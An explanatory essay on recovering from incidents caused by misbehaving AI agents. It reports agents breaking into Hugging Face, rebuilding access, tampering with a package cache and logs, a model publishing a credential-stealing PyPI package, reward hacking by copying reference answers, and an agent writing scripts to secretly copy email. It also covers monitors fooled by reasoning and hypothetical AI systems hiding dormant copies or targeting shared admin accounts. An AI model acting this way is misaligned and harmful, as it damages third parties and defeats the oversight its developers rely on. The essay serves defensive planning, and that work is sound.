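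The same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in four days earlier without knowing who was responsible. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

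By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. A checkpoint with so little traffic is easy to miss without a complete inventory.

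The evidence for the events of 19 July is weaker than the evidence for the breach at Hugging Face. Patel (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that the outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research did not cover the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. What is known about the takeover comes mainly from OpenAI, although the company hired outside specialists, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

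### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, and it checked its published packages for tampering and found none.

Responders had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to know what to rebuild and replace. A person who spent one minute on each would need over 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face used language models instead and finished in hours. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with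 published weights, and ran it on their own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, makes the same recommendation and compares the model to an incident-response firm on retainer. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safety filters on commercial models. Providers could also approve known responders in advance, but companies relying on this would still have to send their logs to an outsider.

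*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Much of it comes from the agents' own logs, which responders recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Such logs need checking, because OpenAI's models sometimes tried to tamper with their logs during tests. Hugging Face matched the entries against its own platform's logs. Even so, the timeline includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the company deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material.

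AI intruders can hallucinate, so the Cloud Security Alliance warns that the evidence may contain invented traces and advises companies to rebuild from known-good copies rather than reconstruct doubtful steps. This makes sense even if nearly all of the evidence is clear. If 1% of 17,600 actions remained in doubt, one real foothold among those 176 might be enough to let an intruder return, and replacing 41 machines would probably be quicker than resolving every doubtful action.

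Responders still need to reconstruct what happened to decide which machines and credentials to replace. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Responders who know all the paths can close them together, which gives an intruder less chance to use one to reopen another.

Hugging Face's recovery was easier than it might have been because the company had to expel an intruder but did not also have to restore a wrecked database. Most of the agent's actions failed, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The incident therefore provides good evidence about eradication but little evidence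 about restoring data after a destructive attack.

### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

Hugging Face could rebuild its own machines, but a company cannot do this for code that strangers have already installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

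In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It was trying to get a fictional company's systems to install it. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

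Withdrawing a package prevents new downloads, but it doesn't uninstall existing copies or retrieve anything they have already sent. The owner of each of the 15 systems has to remove the package, find out what it did and replace every credential it could have read. The publisher can help owners search for the package by circulating its name and file digests. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had published three versions, so a search for the digest of only one could miss the others.

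Owners can't start cleaning up their systems until someone tells them about the incident. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything. A company whose agents legitimately publish software can avoid some of this by holding each release in a private registry for a day while people and scanners check it. Checking after release is a poor substitute, because the malicious package was public for only an hour and 15 systems ran it in that time.

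### Choosing a known-good state

The retailer's engineers needed to know when the agent made its first harmful change so they could choose a restore point for their database. Choosing a known-good version of a whole system is harder because an intruder may have been there long before doing any visible harm. If OpenAI had wanted to restore its package server from a backup in July, the best backup would have depended on which event the responders treated as the start of the intrusion.

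| Event | Date | What a backup from just before it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The server fails | 4 July | The agents' administrator accounts, command add-ons and notes |
| The port-sweep alert | 27 June | The accounts and an add-on from the previous evening |
| Agents gain administrator rights | 26 June | Notes in which agents had shared ways around the network controls |
| The first message-board post | 12 May | At least one file that an agent had written |
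| An agent's first known file on the server | 20 April | Nothing from the agents, as far as OpenAI has confirmed |

A team that dated the incident from the outage would restore the intruders' accounts along with the server. Even the last row is only the earliest event found so far. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. Responders should leave a margin before the earliest known sign and be ready to move the date back.

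Restoring an older state loses more recent work. This hardly matters for a package server, because engineers can download the packages again, but the retailer would lose months of orders. It can avoid this by rebuilding the software from clean copies and bringing over current orders only after checking them. Data can also be harmful. The agents got into Hugging Face through datasets that made its systems run code, so the retailer should transfer plain values, such as names and amounts, and leave behind scripts and stored procedures.

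The clean copies have to come from a source the intruder could not have changed. On 9 July, agents altered the cache of OpenAI's package server so that a request for trusted test software would have returned their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. But if engineers had rebuilt a test machine from that cache, they could have installed the agents' software under a trusted name. Engineers should download software from its original publisher and compare its digest with one from a separate source, such as a signed release record.

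This is easier if the company already replaces machines from a fixed image instead of repairing them in place, a practice known as immutable infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists it among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials on a large scale.

Responders then have to replace every key the intruder could have read, including those nobody saw it use. After 19 July, this would have meant all 956 secrets. Responders should replace the keys from a clean machine after containing the incident, because an intruder who is still inside can read the new keys too. They should start with keys that can create other credentials. If the retailer changes every employee's password but keeps the old signing key, the intruder can forge a token for any employee. Some stolen access also lasts a long time, such as the tokens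 agents obtained from OpenAI's package server on 9 July, which were valid for a year.

Before reconnecting the rebuilt system, responders have to test it. The three failed attempts on 6 July showed only that those requests no longer worked. OpenAI needed to know whether an agent could reach the internet by any route. A better test would have put capable agents on the rebuilt server and asked them to get out. The outside connection would have been physically cut or replaced by a dummy network during the test. OpenAI now plans to use its own models for regular security tests of its research systems. Such tests can miss holes, so it makes sense to reconnect in stages, starting with the least risky work, and to watch outgoing traffic closely for the first few weeks.

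### Thompson's compiler and what verification can establish

Suppose the retailer's engineers rebuild all of their software from source code and read every line first. They could still install a back door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The attack has three steps:

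1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the login program's source finds nothing wrong, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, and then restores the compiler's source to its original form.

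Every source file is now clean, but the working compiler still adds the password to each new login program and copies both changes into each new compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect someone who uses untrusted code to process it. Responders therefore need to be as suspicious of the tools they use to rebuild a system as they are of the system itself.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect the attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler, T, from an independent origin. Let A be the suspect compiler and S the source code that supposedly produced it:

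> X = S compiled with T
>
> Y = S compiled with X
>
> The last step is to check whether Y and A are identical, bit for bit.

X and A will contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if T compiles S correctly, X behaves exactly as S specifies, and so does A if it has no hidden changes. Both should therefore translate S into the same output, which makes Y identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, Y lacks them, and Y and A will not match.

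The method works only if the compiler gives the same output whenever it translates the same source. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file. T may have faults, as long as it translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes. An attacker would therefore have to sabotage both compilers in a matching way, which is much harder if the compilers come from different organisations or if T is a copy from before the intrusion.

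A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to check that it is safe. Digest and signature checks have a similar limit, because both will pass if the intruder changed the file before its publisher released it.

Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its weights have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training program and its data. A developer could repeat the training on independent hardware and compare the results, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from that data, and the data may have caused the fault.

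### Code and checkpoints from a suspect model

After an incident, a company may find that the model that misbehaved also wrote much of its software. The company probably can't afford to throw it all away, and most of it is likely to be harmless. Engineers can use the signed records of each change to identify which code the model wrote and when. They should first review the code that could undermine the recovery, including the software for logins, logging, backups and releases, and rewrite any part they cannot understand. Ordinary tests are probably enough for low-risk code, such as a page that displays opening hours.

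Neither the suspect model nor a closely related one should do the review. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not yet know which models were involved in its intrusion. One turned out to be GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold commercially. A company that uses a hosted model to investigate an attack might therefore be using the same model that carried it out. An independent model can still be misled. Anthropic tested a set of new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. Reviewers should therefore run the code and watch what it does, and give little weight to comments or explanations the suspect model wrote.

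Whether returning a faulty model to an earlier checkpoint helps depends on when the fault appeared. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over part of one training run that produced the research model. In one training task, for example, an agent broke into the place that held the reference answer, copied it and received a reward. An earlier checkpoint might have less of this tendency, but the tendency may have been present to some degree from the start.

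Anthropic's investigation found a different pattern, in which the two main faults were recklessness and biased reasoning. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. This fault appeared in training but did not increase over time, and Anthropic could not find a single cause. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the same model would probably not have removed the biased reasoning.

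Moving to a newer model may help more, but the newer model may also misbehave. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

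Rare faults are also hard to rule out by testing. If a checkpoint misbehaves in a fraction r of runs, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. A checkpoint that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. If a company then runs 1,200 copies of it, it should expect about one of them to misbehave.

The trials also have to match the conditions in which the company will use the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product as they did in its simpler research setup. A checkpoint can therefore pass tests in the product setup but fail them in the research setup. Known-good status applies to the combination of a model, its instructions and its tools, and changing any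 of them calls for new tests.

The developer also has to repair the training process, or the next model may learn the same behavior. It should fix or remove tasks that reward cheating and keep transcripts of the incident out of ordinary training data. It also has to trace models derived from the suspect model, including those trained on its outputs. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. This keeps the checkpoints available to investigators but away from researchers who might start a new training run from one by mistake.

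When no checkpoint passes, a company can use the least faulty one like any untrusted program, with few permissions and no access to the backups or logs. OpenAI does something similar when it restarts its models, approving workloads separately and restricting each one's environment and network access.

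## Failures that end the possibility of recovery

Backups, logs, egress caps and shutdowns all fail sometimes, and so do the people who run them. A company that deploys agents anyway is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Someone notices the misbehaviour in time.
2. Losses before the response stay below some limit.
3. The means of responding survive.
4. The response reaches every copy of the system and every effect of its actions.

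If all four hold, the total loss from an incident stays limited even though prevention failed. This also assumes that the response itself does limited damage, which is safe to assume when pausing one agent but not when switching off a power grid.

### Objections to the four premises

Misbehaviour is easier to notice when it is spread over many small acts. If staff have a 20% chance of noticing each act, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI system that understood this might behave well until a single act was enough to achieve its aim. Staff would then have only a 20% chance of noticing, and the damage might already be beyond repair. Testing can't rule this out because, as Somani and colleagues warn, models may behave differently in tests.

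Waiting is also risky for the AI system, because its developer may replace it before it acts. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks, which would give people a chance to see it try and fail. But this applies only if its successor would have different aims, since the system can leave the decisive act to a successor that is likely to share its aims. A better defence is to ensure that no single act can be decisive, which the second premise concerns.

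People can partly make the second premise true by limiting what agents may do. An agent that can spend £200 a day cannot lose the retailer £1 million overnight. The limit has to cover all agents together, though, since 1,200 agents with £200 each can spend £240,000 a day.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so the danger would remain even if every model had the right aims. They recommend that before giving an AI system a new tool or resource, people consider every action it makes possible and the harm each could do. This is good advice for a single tool, but it is harder to follow when the danger comes from a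 combination of tools that different departments approved in different years.

The third premise fails if an AI system attacks the means of response before doing anything else. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, software cannot close a switch that can only be moved by hand, however intelligent it is, though it could try to persuade someone to close it. Gruetzemacher, who builds on this work, accepts that some routes of attack will stay open and aims to leave an AI system only those whose outcome is highly uncertain.

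The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. In a September 2026 essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed a more capable version of the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. This is a forecast, and nobody was trying to find the copies in the published tests of self-replication. But if he is even partly right, responders will not reach every copy.

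Recovery may not require removing every copy of a misbehaving model, as long as the remaining copies can do only limited harm. People have never removed every copy of some old computer worms, and the internet still works. However, a capable model could look for new attacks, while an old worm only repeats the ones its author wrote. The comparison is therefore more reassuring for small, weak models than for the most advanced ones.

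Even if the argument holds for each incident, it may not hold over many incidents. If the response has a 1% chance of failing permanently in each serious incident, the chance of at least one permanent failure over 100 such incidents is 63%.

Organisations can reduce that 1% by learning from each incident, but only if later failures resemble earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a failure that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 and that looked quite different from the July intrusion. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in text. If so, training intended as a safeguard caused a problem that a different safeguard had to catch.

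Responders can prepare for unfamiliar failures by favouring measures that work whatever the cause. For example, cancelling an agent's credential blocks the access it gave, whether the agent is malicious, confused or broken, whereas a monitoring tool has to detect the misbehaviour first.

### Final and costly failures

A failure is final if no amount of money or work can restore what was lost, and costly if there is some substitute. The table applies this test to six failures. One is the capture of the control plane, the systems that start, stop, authorise and configure other systems.

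| Failure | Final or costly | What substitute remains | What else it can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nobody can locate | Final if they stay hidden, though the harm may be small | Searching, cutting off their access, strengthening likely targets | New attacks, and doubt about whether the incident is over |
| A destroyed or falsified record | Costly | Rebuilding every machine and replacing every credential | Missed footholds, a wrong restore point, slow decisions |
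| A captured control plane | Costly if people can still cut power or cables by hand, otherwise final | A physical shutdown, then rebuilding from outside | Any of the other failures |
| No known-good state | Costly for most software, final for unique data | Reinstalling from publishers, collecting data again from customers and banks | A long outage, and footholds that return with the old system |
| Irreversible harm to people or the world | Final | Care and compensation, and preventing more harm | Loss of staff or services that the recovery needs |
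| Lost authority to act | Usually costly | Automatic limits, or someone else who can act, such as a cloud provider | Delay, during which any other failure can become final |

Stix and colleagues compare scenarios on two scales that help explain the table. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. A fatal accident with a delivery robot is severe for its victim, but the danger ends once someone switches the robot off. An escaped copy of a small model may do little harm for years, but nobody can ever confirm that it is gone.

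A failure can be final for an organisation that cannot survive the cost of recovery, even if every machine is repairable. Suppose the retailer has 40 machines, each of which takes four hours to rebuild, and loses £2,000 in sales for every hour the shop is closed. If a reliable log shows that the agent touched two machines, two engineers can rebuild both in four hours, at a cost of £8,000 in lost sales. If the log is gone, they have to rebuild all 40, which takes ten working days and costs £480,000, more than the £400,000 cost of losing the customer database. If staff can take orders by phone and reduce the loss to £500 an hour, the total falls to £120,000.

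A falsified log can be worse than a missing one, because engineers who trust it will rebuild the wrong machines and bring the system back online with the unauthorized access still in place. If they knew the log was gone, they would rebuild everything.

A developer can lack a known-good state for a model as well as for data. If every saved checkpoint shows the same fault, the developer can still repair the training process and train a new model, though this is expensive.

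Authority is the easiest of these conditions to restore, because a court, an owner or a government can usually give it back, but it may come back too late. If the retailer's director answers the phone at 3:00 a.m., the engineer regains her full authority, but the agent will have reached the backup volume 20 minutes earlier.

### Three safeguards behind one account

The last column of the table matters because calculations of safety often assume that failures happen separately. Suppose the retailer has a log, a backup and a shutdown, and each has a 1% chance of failing in an incident. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

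> 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million incidents

Now suppose one administrator account controls all three, and there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder or agent takes it over. With the account, it can erase the log, delete the backup and disable the shutdown. The chance of losing all three becomes:

> 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.005, or about once in 200 incidents

The shared account makes it about 5,000 times more likely that all three safeguards will fail. More reliable safeguards would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the account. Even if each safeguard failed only 0.1% of the time, the chance of losing all three would still be about one in 200.

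Separating even one safeguard helps much more. If the retailer moves the backup to a second account with its own 0.5% risk of takeover, all three safeguards fail about once in 13,000 incidents. This assumes nobody can get from one account to the other. If the same engineer keeps both passwords on her laptop, the laptop becomes a new shared dependency and the improvement may disappear.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem about AI safety techniques. It examines how far seven techniques share seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique may fail. If every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one. A monitoring model built from the same weights as the agent it watches may have this weakness, because both may make the same mistake.

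The 0.5% may also be too low for an AI system that is looking for a way around its controls because, unlike a random fault, such a system might target the account that gives the most access. In the July 2026 intrusion, for example, agents took a signing key that let its holder become an administrator. Companies can look for such weak points by listing everything each safeguard needs, such as accounts, networks, buildings and people. Anything on every list needs the most protection or, better, a replacement that serves only one safeguard.

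### Gruetzemacher's line between extremely costly and impossible

Gruetzemacher applies to whole societies the distinction between failures people can recover from with severe losses and failures that are final. Where people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, he next asks whether the AI system is working against them. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he proposes circuit-breakers that responders can reset quickly. If the system is working against people, he proposes increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

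He divides the measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 shuts down computing clusters, parts of networks or autonomous robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a rule, responders should move up a class only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the higher class of measures would do.

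The July 2026 intrusion seems to belong in Class 0, since the companies ended it without any wider shutdown. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, still counts it as a significant loss of control because the agents took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The two views are compatible, since Russell is describing who controlled the machines at the time, while Gruetzemacher's classes measure how much people have to shut down to regain control.

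Dormant copies could undo containment. Gruetzemacher describes an adversarial system that has hidden pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that people are relaxing containment, it reassembles the model, which then tries again, using what it learned from its first attempt.

This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running a model across such devices might take excessive computing power and be extremely slow. The system would also have needed to gain access to the devices beforehand without anyone noticing. But even if the dormant copies ran poorly, they would only have to last until one of them reached better hardware.

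He thinks the only certain remedy is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. For example, people might restore electricity but keep the old networks disconnected, and replace the networks and computers before going back online. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. A more practical step is to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them in it until checks are complete. Circuit-breakers should also disconnect systems by default if someone tampers with them.

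To keep recovery possible, Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic permission from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Large power stations would keep a physical shutdown that nobody could bypass over a network, and restarting them would take two people. He also wants countries to prepare food and medical supplies for a shutdown, because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the population to survive it. This lowers C, the cost of stopping, in the retailer's threshold, C ÷ L.

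The distinction between extremely costly and impossible is more useful for planning than during an incident, when responders can't know which kind they face. If they guess wrong, they might give up on a system that they could still have contained, or cause a famine by shutting down infrastructure that the AI system could survive without. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and admits that the boundaries between his classes are unclear. He also says little about how countries would coordinate, although copies of an AI system would probably cross borders. Nobody has tested the framework on an incident or in an exercise.

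### Measures that could work worldwide

If copies of a hostile AI system had already spread around the world, cutting the power to one data centre would not be enough to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. It draws on existing technical literature to consider what would have to be true for each to succeed.

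The first option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth to try to disable the AI system's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna 1 cm long, which may be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may be at least as well shielded. One detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could mistake these for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also knock out the electricity and communications that people would need to fight the AI system, while the system kept operating through backups or shielded robots.

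The second is shutting down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Method | What would have to happen | Why it might not stop the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Nearly all of the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the US, stop announcing how to reach their networks | A capable system might find routes through smaller and private networks |
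| Disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | All 12 organisations that run its root servers shut them down; nine have their headquarters in the US | Many computers keep local copies for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting cables and exchange points | Crews act at many sites around the world, which has over 1,000 exchange points | Private links and satellites would remain |

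The last method could be disruptive even if it were incomplete. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But none of the three methods would remove copies already running, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

The third measure is to release other AI programs against the hostile one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile program needs. A "hunter/killer" program would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these ideas are relatively more likely to work, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control may be too weak to defeat the hostile program, and one with enough freedom to defeat it might become hostile too. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give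 it whole data centres, while the hostile program might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

Such programs cannot immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that a hostile system depends on, so Gruetzemacher would use them after containment to remove the remaining copies. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it in his own, so his general agreement with Vermeer is not fully independent evidence.

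Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI system that has spread worldwide, that countries should therefore coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is essential. He describes his analysis as preliminary, and he considered only measures with global reach, which excluded local ones such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His paper is therefore a weak reason to think that every serious incident would be hopeless. It does give a strong reason to protect the ability to use local measures, which work while responders still know where the copies are.

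### Which conditions to protect first

An organisation with a limited budget can rank the conditions for recovery by whether each has a substitute if it fails and how many of the others would fail with it.

The control plane comes first on the second question because whoever controls the accounts that manage the log, the backups and the shutdown can take away nearly everything else. The retailer can protect it by splitting those accounts and keeping one way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on any of them, such as unplugging the network connection of the machine that runs it. A developer's control plane also includes the systems that grant access to the weights.

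The next priority is to protect what can't be replaced. A developer should spend heavily on keeping its weights in known places, because a copy that gets out can't be reliably recovered. The retailer has no weights, so it should instead keep one copy of its customer data that nobody can delete remotely. Both should require approval or a delay before an agent does anything that could injure someone, disclose a secret or destroy unique data. Keeping copies of known-good software is less urgent, since engineers can usually download it again.

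The log ranks lower because money can replace much of what it provides. It still matters because replacing it can be very expensive, as the retailer's £480,000 bill shows. But a company needs a working shutdown to stop the damage from growing, even if its log is perfect, and once the damage stops, it can rebuild everything without a log.

Naming who has the authority to stop each system takes an afternoon, so an organisation can do it before starting on the other measures. None of those measures help if nobody is allowed to use them, so authority would rank near the top if protecting it took more work.

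### A case where the record comes first

Exercises at RAND show where this ranking fails. Over two months starting in spring 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran a two-hour scenario called "Robot Insurgency" with four groups (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played National Security Council members who had to advise the president.

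In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on who or what they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was an AI system that had escaped control, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to secure networks and stop the system from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they gave high priority to quickly identifying the cause, which depends on trustworthy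 records of where the agents came from and what they did.

In this case, a government that protected its ability to shut systems down first and its records last could make the disaster worse. Without those records, it might respond against the wrong opponent. Rebuilding its computers would not reveal who was responsible or undo a war.

Participants did identify some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them, and they wanted backups for essential services. In one exercise, participants asked for a communication system that a hostile AI system could not have compromised. These requests fit the general ranking because they protect what people need to respond.

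The exercises show what experienced people would want to know, but they don't test whether the government could identify the attacker in time or whether any response would succeed. RAND wrote the scenario to focus on loss of control, told participants the answer after a fictional week, and made small changes to the scenario between runs. Vermeer is one of the four authors, so the exercises and his study of global measures may share some assumptions.

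The same uncertainty arose in a milder form in November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. Without reliable records to trace these faults, officials might have had to choose between ignoring a possible attack and shutting down healthy systems.

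An organisation can check in advance whether it might face such a choice by listing the plausible causes of an incident and writing down what it would do in the first hour for each. The retailer's list might include a faulty agent, a thief with the agent's credential, and a dishonest employee. In all three cases the engineers would cancel the credential, so they can do that first and investigate later. Hugging Face likewise removed its intruders before it knew whose they were. If two causes require opposite responses and the wrong response would do permanent harm, the organisation needs to protect the record as well as it protects the shutdown, and to keep a copy that responders can read when their main network is down.
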